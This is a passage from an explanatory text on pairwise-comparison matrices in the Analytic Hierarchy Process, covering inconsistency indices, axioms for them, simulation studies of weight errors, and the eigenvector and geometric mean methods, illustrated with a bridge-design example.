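With four objects, the smaller matrices are the triads. The triads of the bridge matrix have CI* values of 0.17, 0.32, 0.30 and 2.72, and their average, 0.88, is the CI* of the whole matrix. This doesn't hold for CI, which averages 0.043 over the four triads but is 0.065 for the whole matrix.

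Dividing by the random index corrects much of this. Obata and Shiraishi generated 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven objects and compared each with its smaller matrices. CR departed from the property at four objects but nearly satisfied it at five or more. This supports Saaty's reason for replacing CI with CR, at least for random matrices, which are much more inconsistent than a careful expert's.

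The GCI shares this property with CI*, because it equals a third of the average of (ln m)² over all triads and the same counting argument applies. This may be why the GCI's limits hardly change for five or more objects. Obata and Shiraishi do not propose a limit for CI*, and one would be hard to set because a single very inconsistent triad can dominate the average. In the bridge matrix, the triad of cost, speed and appearance accounts for 78 per cent of the total.

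### Five axioms

Researchers have proposed many other indices, usually with no more justification than that they seem reasonable. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, set out five conditions that they thought any such index should meet:

1. All consistent matrices get the same value, and no inconsistent matrix gets it.
2. Listing the objects in a different order does not change the value.
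3. Raising every answer to the same power greater than 1, which intensifies all the preferences, never lowers the value.
4. If an analyst takes a consistent matrix and moves one answer further and further from its original value, the index never falls.
5. The index is continuous, so a tiny change in an answer cannot make it jump.

The third condition needs some defence. An expert who says that A is twice B, B is twice C and C is twice A has contradicted themselves. If they say "eight times" in each case instead, the contradiction is plainer, so Brunelli and Fedrizzi argue that no index should give it a lower inconsistency score.

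They proved that CI, GCI and CI* satisfy all five conditions. Four other indices do not:

| Index | What it measures | Conditions it fails | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden and Wang | Gaps between the weights and each rescaled column | 3, with geometric mean weights | 4 |
| Barzilai's relative error | Share of the variation in the logarithms that the weights leave unexplained | 4 and 5 | |
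| Stein and Mizzi's harmonic index | How far the columns are from being proportional | 3 | |
| Ramík and Korviny | Largest gap between an answer and the ratio of the weights | 4 | 3 |

Some inconsistency indices can fail seriously. In one example, the harmonic index first rises as the preferences intensify, then falls back towards zero, the value for perfect consistency. Barzilai's index, which is 0.08 for the bridge matrix, can take its highest possible value, 1, for a matrix that is almost consistent. This happens when A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each by a ratio of 1.001. The three weights are then equal, so they explain none of the variation in the answers, however small it is.

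Brunelli and Fedrizzi did not test Koczkodaj's index, but it satisfies their conditions. Raising the answers to a power raises every mismatch to the same power, and moving one answer of a consistent matrix away from its original value increases the mismatch of every triad that includes it. The count of circular triads fails the first condition because it is zero for the bridge matrix, and it also fails the fifth.

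The axioms rule out some bad indices, but they don't settle which of CI, GCI, CI* and K to use, and these four give conflicting results on real matrices. The axioms also don't show whether the weights are accurate, which is what someone dividing a budget would most like to know.

### Does a lower index mean better weights?

Grzybowski distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: how far a matrix departs from the transitivity rule, how reliable the expert is, and how useful the matrix is for estimating the weights. To study the third, he had to know the true weights, so he simulated experts on a computer.

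For each simulated matrix he drew a set of true weights for four objects at random and calculated the exact ratios. In three quarters of the cases he multiplied one ratio by a large error between 2 and 4. He multiplied the others by small errors, nearly all between 0.5 and 1.5. Then he rounded the answers to the scale, filled in the reciprocals, and calculated the weights and the indices. He did this 240,000 times and sorted the matrices into 15 classes by CI. The table shows seven of the classes. The error in the weights is the average absolute difference between the true weights and those from Saaty's method, where the weights sum to 1.

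| CI | Average error | Best tenth of matrices: error below | Worst tenth: error above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| 0.016 to 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 0.039 to 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| 0.061 to 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.074 |
| 0.083 to 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 0.094 to 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| Above 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.063 |

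The error in the weights grows with CI up to about 0.06 and then stops growing. For four objects, the 0.1 limit on CR corresponds to a CI of 0.09, in the middle of the range where the error is no longer growing, so matrices that narrowly fail have weights as good as those that narrowly pass. The bridge matrix is in the CI class from 0.061 to 0.072. If the engineer made errors like Grzybowski's, each weight is off by about 0.04 on average, and an analyst would have gained little by demanding a slightly lower CR.

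CI tracks error more closely when the error is measured relative to the size of each weight. The rank correlation between the CI of a class and its average error was 0.94 for relative error and 0.54 for absolute error. This may be because the highest CI values come partly from very unequal weights, whose true ratios the scale cannot express. The smallest weights then have large relative errors but add little to the absolute error.

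Grzybowski proposed averaging 1 − 1/m over all triads instead of using only the worst triad, as K does. This index followed the average absolute error perfectly across the 15 classes. Its value for the bridge matrix is 0.49, which gives a forecast average error of 0.040, nearly the same as CI's forecast. With more than seven objects, the differences between the indices almost disappeared.

He also ran two simpler experiments. When he made the error in a single answer larger and larger, every index rose along with the error in the weights. When he multiplied more and more answers by the same factor, the relationship was much weaker. The rank correlation between CI and the average absolute error was 0.23 for four objects and 0.54 for seven. The correlation for K was slightly negative, because K depends on the size of the worst mismatch and not on how many answers are wrong.

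Kazibudzki (2017), in *The quality of priority ratios estimation*, used a similar design with 10,000 matrices, a large error in every one, and weights from the geometric mean. He found that none of six existing indices predicted the error well for four objects, and proposed another:

the average of (ln m)² over all triads, divided by 1 + its largest value

The average error rose steadily with this index, from 0.025 in the lowest of his 15 classes to 0.071 in the highest. The bridge matrix has an index of 0.23, which puts it in a class with an average error of 0.053. A tenth of the matrices in that class had errors below 0.022 and another tenth had errors above 0.094, so the index can predict the average error well and still be a poor guide to the error in a particular matrix. The forecast also depends on the errors the researcher chose to simulate. Neither simulation included the systematic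 distortion that Bernasconi and colleagues found in most of their students.

### What an analyst can conclude from a low CR

Grzybowski gives examples of individual matrices that depart far from the averages. In one, the true weights are 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10, and the expert gets two of the six answers wrong. The matrix passes the test, with a CI of 0.017 and an average error of 0.036 using Saaty's method. If the expert also gets a third answer wrong, the matrix still passes and CI more than triples to 0.058, but the error falls to 0.015 because the new mistake happens to offset the others.

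In another example, the expert's only errors come from rounding. The true weights are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and the nearest whole-number answers form a perfectly consistent matrix, with a CI of 0. However, its weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the first two objects are wrongly tied and the average error is 0.025.

Rounding would do less harm if the expert judged each pair in both directions, but CI could then be negative, which has no meaning as a degree of inconsistency. In Kazibudzki's example, the true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. With the reciprocal rule, the rounded matrix is consistent and the average error is 0.036. If the expert instead rounds both halves of the matrix separately, so that 7/5 becomes 1 and 5/7 becomes 1/2, the error of Saaty's method falls to 0.020 and CI becomes −0.09. CI can be negative because λmax is guaranteed to be at least n only when the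 entries are reciprocal.

Saaty called consistency necessary but not sufficient for a good set of judgements. It is certainly not sufficient, since an expert can have a low CR while being coherently wrong or exaggerating every preference by the same power. Calling it necessary is too strong if it means that a matrix has to pass the 0.1 test. Saaty's children failed that test when they compared the brightness of the chairs, yet their results were close to the true shares.

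A high CR is therefore best treated as a reason to recheck the answers, and a low one as a sign that random errors are probably modest. Whether modest errors matter depends on the gaps between the weights. Kazibudzki compares two sets of weights with the same inconsistency. If the weights are 0.345, 0.335 and 0.32, errors of a few hundredths could put the three objects in any order. If they are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, errors of that size would not change the order.

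## Weights from the principal eigenvector

Saaty's method for calculating weights starts from the fact that multiplying a consistent matrix A by its weights w makes each weight n times as large:

Aw = nw

An analyst who has only the matrix can therefore find the weights by solving this equation. If the matrix is inconsistent, no set of positive weights solves it. But Saaty pointed out that small changes in a matrix cause only small changes in its eigenvalues, so a nearly consistent matrix should have an eigenvalue close to n that can take its place. That is the principal eigenvalue:

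Aw = λmax w

By Perron's theorem, this equation has a solution with positive weights, and all such solutions are multiples of one another, so only one sums to 1. The eigenvector method uses that solution as the weights. Saaty, in *Hard Mathematics Applied to Soft Decisions*, motivates the method with the consistent case, but that case doesn't prove that the method is right for inconsistent answers.

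For the bridge matrix, the weights are 51.6 per cent for safety, 26.3 for cost, 14.2 for speed and 7.9 for appearance. Cost illustrates what the equation requires of the weights. The engineer judged cost half as important as safety, which gives it a weight of half of 51.6, or 25.8. The engineer also judged it 3 times as important as speed, which gives 42.6, and 2 times as important as appearance, which gives 15.8. Its own weight, 26.3, counts as a fourth estimate. The four estimates average 27.6, which is 4.9 per cent above 26.3.

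The average estimate for each of the other criteria is also 4.9 per cent above its weight, because λmax/n is 4.196/4, or 1.049. If the analyst replaced every weight with its average estimate and rescaled, the weights would not change. No other positive weights have this property.

### Finding the weights by repeated multiplication

The analyst can start with any positive weights, multiply the matrix by them, rescale the result to sum to 100 and repeat. If the starting weights are equal, the first multiplication adds up each row of the bridge matrix. The sums are 14, 6.5, 4.58 and 1.98, and rescaling them gives the first line of results in the table.

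| Multiplications | Safety | Cost | Speed | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 27.1 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 14.1 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 26.3 | 14.2 | 7.9 |

The process works because any starting list is a mixture of the principal eigenvector and a remainder. Each multiplication makes the eigenvector part 4.196 times as large and shrinks the remainder, because the matrix's other eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size. Each round cuts the error to roughly a fifth.

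Saaty (1991), in *Some Mathematical Concepts of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes an equivalent procedure. The analyst raises the matrix to successively higher powers, sums each row, rescales the sums, and stops when the weights from one power to the next differ by less than a small amount. He also gives a quick way to find λmax by multiplying each column's sum by that column's weight and adding the results. For the bridge, this again gives 4.196.

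A shortcut is to rescale each column to sum to 1 and average each row. For the bridge this gives 51.7, 26.0, 14.2 and 8.1, which are close to the eigenvector weights. But Saaty advised against shortcuts for important decisions, because even a close approximation can put two objects in a different order.

### Counting indirect comparisons

Saaty read the powers of the matrix as a way to take indirect comparisons into account. Each entry of the squared matrix adds up the comparisons that run through one intermediate object. For cost against appearance, there are four such paths:

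- through safety, 1/2 × 7 = 3.5
- through cost itself, 1 × 2 = 2
- through speed, 3 × 3 = 9
- through appearance itself, 2 × 1 = 2

The values of the four paths from cost to appearance add up to 16.5, an average of 4.1. The direct answer of 2 appears twice among them, but the paths through safety and speed give larger values and raise the average. The cube of the matrix adds up the paths with two intermediate objects, and higher powers add up longer paths. The sum of a row measures how far one object dominates all the others along paths of a given length. As the paths get longer, the rescaled row sums converge to the eigenvector weights, in which cost is 3.3 times as important as appearance.

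Indirect comparisons add no information in a consistent matrix, but when the matrix is inconsistent, every answer affects every weight. In one of Saaty's examples, which compared the wealth of seven countries, the United States had 3.5 times the weight of Japan. When he removed the Soviet Union from the matrix and kept the other answers the same, the ratio fell to 2.7.

### Is the eigenvector necessary?

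Saaty acknowledged that there are infinitely many ways to get weights from a matrix, but he thought only the principal eigenvector was justified. His conference paper *Decision-Making with the AHP* (2001) presented it as a necessary representation of priorities when a matrix is consistent or nearly so. *Why is the Principal Eigenvector Necessary?* (Saaty and Vargas, 2012) required priorities to be unique and to capture the dominance expressed in the expert's judgments.

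The eigenvector meets these requirements in a certain sense. It uses every direct and indirect comparison, and it is the only set of weights that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. Saaty also proved that if one object's entries are at least as large as another's in every column, its weight is at least as large too. In the bridge matrix, this guarantees that safety's weight is at least as large as cost's. It guarantees nothing about cost and speed, since speed is 3 times as important as appearance and cost only 2 times.

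Even if indirect comparisons should count, it doesn't follow that the analyst should add them. Taking the geometric mean of the same paths is at least as natural for ratios, and it leads to the geometric mean method. Uniqueness doesn't justify Saaty's choice of eigenvector either, because the same matrix has another one that is equally justified.

### How much less important?

Suppose the analyst asks the engineer how many times *less* important one criterion is than another. Cost is 2 times less important than safety, speed is 4 times less important, and so on. These answers contain the same information as before, and the new matrix is the original with its rows and columns exchanged. The eigenvector method applied to this matrix gives each criterion a weight of unimportance. The reciprocals of those weights, rescaled, should equal the importance weights.

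The usual method and the reversed question give the same weights only if the matrix is consistent, if it compares no more than three objects, or in some special cases. For the bridge, the reversed question gives 54.7, 24.7, 13.3 and 7.4 per cent. The order is the same, but safety gains three percentage points, although the engineer has not changed any judgments. The usual method takes the right eigenvector of the matrix and the reversed question leads to the left one, so researchers call the fault right-left asymmetry.

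Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out in 1979, two years after Saaty's paper, that the ranking can depend on whether experts are asked how much more important or how much less important one object is than another. The two questions lead to different eigenvectors, and they saw no reason to prefer one to the other. Bozóki and Csató give an example from Dodd, Donegan and McMaster in which reversing the question changes which object ranks first. An expert compares five objects and judges the first two to be equally important. The expert judges the first to be 3, 9 and 9 times as important as the other three, and the second to be 5, 8 and 5 times as important. The usual question gives the first object 36.6 per cent and the second 39.0, while the reversed question gives them 40.6 and 36.4. The consistency ratio is 0.082, so the matrix passes Saaty's test.

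The two questions can give different weights even in a simple case. Suppose an expert judges A to be 3 times as important as each of B, C and D, and also judges B to be 1.5 times as important as C, C 1.5 times as important as D, and D 1.5 times as important as B. B, C and D are in the same position, so they should have equal weights, and A should presumably have 3 times the weight of each, or 50 per cent of the total. But the eigenvector method gives A 49.0 per cent, and the reversed question gives it 51.0 per cent.

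The difference comes from adding ratios. B's row contains 1.5 for its win over C and 1/1.5, or 0.67, for its loss to D. Their product is 1, the same as for two ties, but their sum is 2.17 instead of 2. Contradictory answers therefore raise the weights of B, C and D. When the question is reversed, the same sum raises their unimportance instead.

Csató (2022), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, measured how large the differences usually are. He simulated 18 million matrices, three million for each size from four to nine objects. For each matrix he drew random weights between 1 and 9, calculated their exact ratios, and shifted every ratio at random by up to 1, 2 or 3 points on the scale. He then calculated the weights in both directions and compared them.

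At low inconsistency, the distance between the two sets of weights grew almost in proportion to the CR. It then grew more slowly and, for most matrix sizes, peaked at a CR between 0.22 and 0.4. With seven or more objects and a CR of about 0.1, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two sets was about 0.9, so they ranked about one pair of objects in twenty in opposite orders. For seven objects, which form 21 pairs, that is about one pair per matrix.

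Ishizaka and Lusti concluded in 2006, from 2,500 simulated matrices, that reversing the question changes the order only of objects with very close weights. This may well be true of most changes. In one of Csató's matrices, with a CR of 0.078, the usual and reversed questions rank five objects in exactly opposite orders, but all the weights lie between 19 and 21 per cent. Another matrix, with a CR of 0.099, is a counterexample to Ishizaka and Lusti's conclusion. The usual question gives its fifth object 38.1 per cent and its second 33.2, while the reversed question gives the fifth 33.4 and the second 37.8.

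Even an acceptable CR therefore does not ensure that the eigenvector method picks the same winner in both directions. This is the method's most serious fault at the inconsistency that analysts normally accept, and it is also connected with failures that arise when they combine several experts' answers. Csató recommends using a range of weights that widens with inconsistency, which for the bridge would put safety's weight between about 52 and 55 per cent. He also found that when the CR is below 0.1, the geometric mean method gives weights almost exactly halfway between the two eigenvectors.

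### What a win is worth

Some matrices record only the winner of each comparison. The analyst enters a number p for a win and 1/p for a loss, but the data don't determine p. Ideally, the choice of p would affect how far apart the weights are but not their order.

With the eigenvector method, it can affect both. Bozóki and Csató retell an example from Genest, Lapointe and Drury (1993) about a chess tournament in which six players each play every other player once. Player 1 beats everyone except Player 4, who loses every other game. Player 3 loses only to Player 1. Players 2, 5 and 6 each beat Player 4, lose to Players 1 and 3, and win one of their two games against each other, so each has two wins. The table shows the eigenvector weights, in per cent, for two values of p.

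| Value of a win | Player 1 | Player 3 | Players 2, 5 and 6 (each) | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.3 | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 22.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |

If a win counts as p = 3, Player 4 comes last, as expected with only one win. If p = 5, Player 4 ranks above the three players with two wins each, all of whom beat Player 4. The order changes at a p of about 3.5. The eigenvector method gives more credit for a win against an opponent with a higher weight, and Player 4's one win was against the best player. As p grows, that win comes to outweigh the four losses.

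The CR of these matrices is about 0.4 when p is 3. When p is 5, it is about 1, which means they are as inconsistent as random answers. An analyst who follows the 0.1 rule would reject them all. However, sports results can't be revised to make them more consistent, and people do derive weights from them.

Bozóki and Csató describe a proposal to divide Formula One prize money among the teams using a pairwise-comparison matrix. The entry for two teams is the number of times one team's cars finished ahead of the other's, divided by the number of times the reverse happened. The organisers can raise all the entries to a power, and a higher power makes the division less equal. The order of the teams should not depend on the power. With the eigenvector method and the results of the 2014 season, however, McLaren receives more than Ferrari if the power is above 0.11 and more than Williams if it is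 above 1.5. A power as low as 0.11 brings every ratio close to 1, so the matrix must be nearly consistent when McLaren passes Ferrari. Low inconsistency therefore does not always prevent teams with close weights from changing order.

The problem also affects verbal answers. Two of the scales that convert words into numbers, the power scale and the root scale, are the square and the square root of Saaty's scale. Switching between them raises every entry to a power, which can change the eigenvector ranking even though the expert's words stay the same. The geometric mean ranking does not change.

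### Gaining a comparison and losing weight

An expert who raises one answer in favour of an object expects that object to do better, or at least no worse. Csató and Petróczy (2020), in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*, turned this expectation into two conditions. Rank monotonicity requires that the object not fall behind any object it matched or beat before, and weight monotonicity requires that its share of the total weight not fall.

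When an expert raises an object's rating against another, the principal eigenvector can give that object less weight. In one matrix of six objects, the expert rates the first object 8 times as important as the third and the third 5 times as important as the second, but rates the first only 0.3 times as important as the second. If the expert raises that 0.3 to 0.5, the first object's share of the weight falls, and the fifth object overtakes it.

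The change increases the first object's weight before rescaling. But the fifth object is 4 times as important as the first, so its weight depends heavily on the first object's and also rises. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 can then leave the first object with a smaller weight than it had before the change. The mathematician Edmund Landau had found a similar fault in 1914 when he studied how to divide tournament prizes, though his tables did not follow the reciprocal rule.

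The six-object matrix has a CR above 0.4. To find out how often such cases occur, Csató and Petróczy generated random matrices, raised each answer above the diagonal by one step on Saaty's scale, and compared the weights before and after.

- With four objects, they checked all 24,137,569 possible matrices and found no violation of either condition.
- With five to ten objects, between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent of the random matrices violated rank monotonicity, and less than 0.1 per cent violated weight monotonicity.
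- Violations of rank monotonicity became more common as the CR rose, reaching about 2 per cent of the most inconsistent matrices. None appeared below a CR of 0.2.

This is good evidence for small matrices but weaker evidence for large ones, because random answers about many objects are almost never that consistent. In a separate run of 100 million random matrices of ten objects, only 41,826 had a CR below 0.5. Still, nobody has published a case of this fault in a matrix that passes Saaty's test, so analysts whose matrices pass have little reason to worry about it. Csató and Petróczy conclude that the eigenvector is questionable for data that are inconsistent by nature, such as sports results, where it could reward a team for playing worse.

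### Weights that other weights beat

When the answers are inconsistent, bringing one ratio of weights closer to its answer usually moves another further away, and a method has to strike some balance. It should not, however, miss an improvement that costs nothing. In symbols, a set of weights w is Pareto efficient if there is no other set v for which

|a_ij − v_i/v_j| ≤ |a_ij − w_i/w_j| for every pair i, j

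with a strictly smaller difference for at least one pair. If such a set v exists, w is inefficient.

The eigenvector weights for the bridge are inefficient. Bozóki and Csató multiply safety's weight by about 1.02 and leave the other three unchanged. The table compares the ratios before and after this change.

| Comparison | Engineer's answer | Eigenvector weights | With safety raised |
|---|---|---|---|
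| Safety to cost | 2 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| Safety to speed | 4 | 3.63 | 3.71 |
| Safety to appearance | 7 | 6.52 | 6.66 |
| Cost to speed | 3 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Cost to appearance | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Speed to appearance | 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

All three comparisons with safety improve, and the other three do not change. After rescaling, the weights are 52.1, 26.0, 14.0 and 7.8 per cent.

The improvement is possible because the eigenvector weights understate safety in every comparison. Furtado and Johnson (2024), in *Efficiency of the singular vector of a reciprocal matrix*, credit a general test for efficiency to Blanquero, Carrizosa and Conde. In this test, an arrow runs from object i to object j whenever w_i/w_j is at least as large as the answer a_ij. The weights are efficient exactly when every object can be reached from every other by following the arrows. With the eigenvector weights for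 the bridge, arrows run from cost to appearance, from appearance to speed and from speed back to cost, and all three have arrows to safety. No arrow leaves safety, so the weights fail the test. After the change, the weight of safety is exactly 2 times that of cost, which adds an arrow from safety to cost, and the weights pass.

The eigenvector weights for A, B, C and D are inefficient. They make A 2.88 times as important as each of the others, although the expert said 3 every time. Raising A's weight until the ratio is exactly 3 improves three comparisons and harms none. The example follows a pattern from Bozóki (2014), *Inefficient weights from pairwise comparison matrices with arbitrarily small inconsistency*. The weights remain inefficient even if B, C and D beat one another in a cycle by a ratio only slightly above 1, so no limit on the CR can rule out the problem.

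The eigenvector weights are always efficient if changing one or two answers, with their reciprocals, would make the matrix consistent. Furtado and Johnson prove that the weights are also efficient if deleting one object would leave a consistent matrix. This covers an otherwise consistent expert who makes one slip or misjudges one object throughout.

Furtado and Johnson generated 10,000 random matrices of each of several sizes to see how common inefficient weights are. They also tested their own alternative, the left singular vector, which is the principal eigenvector of the matrix multiplied by its transpose (the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged).

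| Objects | Inefficient eigenvector weights | Inefficient singular vector weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Bozóki and Csató report similar results from a simulation with 50,000 matrices of each size. About 10 per cent of the eigenvectors were inefficient for four, five and six objects, and fewer than 1 per cent for 17 or more. Both simulations used random answers, so they do not show how often eigenvectors are inefficient among matrices that pass Saaty's test. There is very little evidence from real surveys. Bozóki and Csató mention a study of public transport in which only one matrix had more than three objects, and its eigenvector weights were inefficient.

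How much this matters depends on the size of the available improvement. For the bridge, correcting the weights moves half a percentage point to safety, while reversing the question moved three. Raising safety's share to any value between 52.1 and 52.6 per cent gives efficient weights that improve on the eigenvector's under the definition above, and the definition does not determine which of these values is best.

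One can avoid the choice by calculating the weights in both directions and taking the geometric mean of the two results for each object. Bozóki and Csató cite a proof that this always gives efficient weights. Taking the geometric mean of each row also always gives efficient weights, and it requires no eigenvectors.

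## Weights from the geometric mean

The geometric mean method needs only a calculator. The analyst multiplies the n entries in each row of the matrix, takes the nth root of the product, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When Williams and Crawford proposed it, they acknowledged that a RAND colleague, Edwin Paxson, had already used it with "little more justification than his strong intuition". They justified the method by treating the expert's answers as statistical data.

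### From the error model to the row mean

The derivation starts from Saaty's model of random errors:

a_ij = (w_i / w_j) × e_ij

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln a_ij = ln w_i − ln w_j + ln e_ij

The analyst knows the left side and wants the logarithms of the weights. Least squares chooses the weights that minimise S, the sum over all pairs of (ln a_ij − ln w_i + ln w_j)². At the minimum, the derivative of S with respect to each ln w_i is zero, which means that for every object i

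sum over j of (ln a_ij − ln w_i + ln w_j) = 0

Rearranging gives n × ln w_i = (sum over j of ln a_ij) + (sum over j of ln w_j). The last sum is the same for every object, so it only scales all the weights by a common factor, and we can set it to zero. Then ln w_i is the average of the logarithms of the entries in row i, and w_i is the geometric mean of the row.

| Criterion | Product of the row | Fourth root | Geometric mean weight (%) | Eigenvector weight (%) |
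|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 56 | 2.736 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
| Cost | 3 | 1.316 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Speed | 1/4 | 0.707 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Appearance | 1/42 | 0.393 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The criteria rank in the same order, and safety gains 1.5 percentage points. The new weights make safety 2.08, 3.87 and 6.96 times as important as the other three criteria, while the engineer's ratios were 2, 4 and 7. One ratio is too high and two are too low, and the three errors cancel when multiplied. The condition above makes the errors cancel in every row, so the method can't understate an object in all its comparisons, as the eigenvector did with safety. S is 0.758 with these weights and 0.770 with the eigenvector's.

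Unlike the eigenvector, the geometric mean gives the same weights when the analyst reverses the question, because reversing it turns every row product into its reciprocal. Both methods pass a second test, although Crawford and Williams claimed that the eigenvector fails it. If the analyst multiplies every a_ij by v_i/v_j for some set of positive numbers v, each weight w_i should become v_i times as large. The eigenvector passes because, if Aw = λw, row i of the new matrix multiplied by the new weights gives λ times the new weight v_i w_i.

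### Independent errors and shared ones

Crawford and Williams also gave a statistical reason for using least squares. Suppose the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every pair. The likelihood of a given set of answers is then proportional to e^(−S/2σ²), so it is greatest for the weights with the smallest S. The geometric mean gives these weights and is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate.

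The lognormal distribution suits ratios because, under it, an expert is as likely to double the true ratio as to halve it, and it makes no difference which half of the matrix the expert fills in. Even if the errors are not lognormal, the geometric mean method gives the most precise linear unbiased estimates of the log weights, provided the errors in the log ratios have mean zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

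Correlation between errors is more damaging. Suppose the engineer has just read about a bridge collapse and overstates safety by a factor of 1.5 in every comparison. The ratio of safety's weight to each other weight is then also 1.5 times too high. The inflated answers are exactly as consistent with each other as the original ones, so S does not change and nothing in the matrix reveals the mistake. Adding more criteria doesn't help, because the engineer would overstate safety against those too.

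If the errors are more mildly correlated but still average out to zero, the weights are right on average, but the geometric mean is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate. An analyst who knew the correlations could do better by giving some answers more influence. The distortion that Bernasconi and colleagues found in most of their students violates a different assumption, that errors average out to zero, because those students understated large ratios.

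### Averaging the sixteen sets of weights

The same weights can also be derived without reference to errors. The engineer's answers contain 16 spanning trees, the minimal sets of answers that link all four criteria, and each tree gives its own set of weights. Vitaliy Tsyganok proposed calculating the weights from every tree and averaging them. Lundy, Siraj and Greco (2017), in *The mathematical equivalence of the "spanning tree" and row geometric mean*, proved that the geometric mean of these sets of weights equals the weights from the geometric mean of the rows.

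Each tree connects cost to appearance, for example, by exactly one route. Multiplying the answers along that route gives the ratio of cost to appearance that the tree implies.

| Route from cost to appearance | Implied ratio | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 8 |
| Through safety | 3.5 | 3 |
| Through speed | 9 | 3 |
| Through safety, then speed | 6 | 1 |
| Through speed, then safety | 5.25 | 1 |

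The geometric mean of these 16 ratios is 3.35, which equals the fourth root for cost divided by the one for appearance (1.316/0.393). The direct answer has the most influence because it appears in half of the trees. With n objects, each answer appears in 2/n of the trees, so the direct answer has less influence as the matrix grows.

Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, gave a shorter proof, which also covers matrices with missing answers. If a tree leaves out an answer, adding it creates a loop, and removing another answer from that loop produces a second tree. The errors that the two trees make on the swapped answers cancel, and every error has exactly one such partner. A complete matrix for n objects has n^(n−2) trees, or 100 million for ten objects, so this is an impractical way to calculate the weights. It is useful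 for interpreting them, because it shows that the geometric mean counts every minimal set of answers equally, including the sets that contain the expert's worst answer.

### The RAND simulations

Crawford and Williams tested the two methods on simulated experts. They set the true weights of 5, 7 or 10 objects in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplied each true ratio by an independent random error, and calculated the weights both ways. The errors were either lognormal or the ratio of two numbers drawn uniformly from an interval. The variance of their logarithms ranged from 0.01 (a typical error of about 10 per cent) to 1 (a typical error of a factor of 2.7). They generated 5,000 matrices for each combination with small errors and 1,000 for each of the others.

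They measured accuracy in two ways, by the squared errors of the logarithms of the weights and by the squared errors of the weights themselves. The table shows results for the second measure with non-lognormal errors, a combination for which the theory doesn't guarantee that the geometric mean will be the most accurate.

| Objects | Variance of log errors | Average CI | Eigenvector's squared error (geometric mean = 1) | Matrices where geometric mean was closer |
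|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 1.01 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.195 | 1.08 | 61% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.451 | 1.26 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 1.03 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.219 | 1.08 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.519 | 1.35 | 74% |

The geometric mean was at least as accurate as the eigenvector throughout, but its advantage was tiny at the levels of inconsistency that analysts accept. For seven objects, a CR of 0.1 corresponds to a CI of 0.132, and below that the eigenvector's squared error was about 1 per cent larger. The advantage was greater when Crawford and Williams measured closeness by logarithms, and with ten objects and the largest errors the geometric mean was closer for 82 per cent of the matrices. Two sentences in their report call the eigenvector better, but the tables show that this is a slip.

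They compared how well the methods recover the order of the objects because referees insisted, but they thought this was "a red herring", since an analyst who only wants an order can ask for a ranking. With lognormal errors, the geometric mean did better in 36 of 42 comparisons and the eigenvector in two, with four ties. The margins were modest even with ten objects and the largest errors, where 1,000 matrices produced 2,667 reversals with the geometric mean and 2,852 with the eigenvector.

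The simulation also suited the geometric mean, because the simulated experts made independent errors and could answer with any number. Real experts have to choose from a scale and may distort every answer in the same direction.

### Why the two methods nearly agree

Genest and Rivest (1994), in *A Statistical Look at Saaty's Method of Estimating Pairwise Preferences*, also treated the answers as noisy measurements of underlying ratios. In such a model it is easy to see why the methods agree when the errors are small. Write each answer as (w_i/w_j) × (1 + d_ij), where d_ij is small, and the eigenvector's estimate of each weight as w_i × (1 + x_i). Row i of Saaty's equation becomes

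sum over j of (1 + d_ij)(1 + x_j) = λmax × (1 + x_i)

λmax exceeds n by an amount that depends on the squares of the errors, so we can replace λmax with n. If we also ignore products of small numbers, x_i is the average of d_ij over the row plus a constant that is the same for every object. The geometric mean has the same relative error, because ln(1 + d) is approximately d. So the two methods differ only in terms that involve squares and products of errors.

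Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, raises every entry of the comparison matrix to a power k, calculates the eigenvector, and takes the kth root of each weight. With k = 1 this is Saaty's method, and as k approaches 0 the weights approach those given by the geometric mean.

Larger errors can separate the methods in practice. Lipovetsky (2020), in *Priority Vector Estimation*, recalculated a classic AHP example in which a family compares eight criteria for choosing a house. The CR is 0.17, so the matrix fails Saaty's test. Both methods put financing first, but they disagree about second place:

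| Criterion | Eigenvector (%) | Geometric mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| Size of house | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| General condition | 16.7 | 16.7 |

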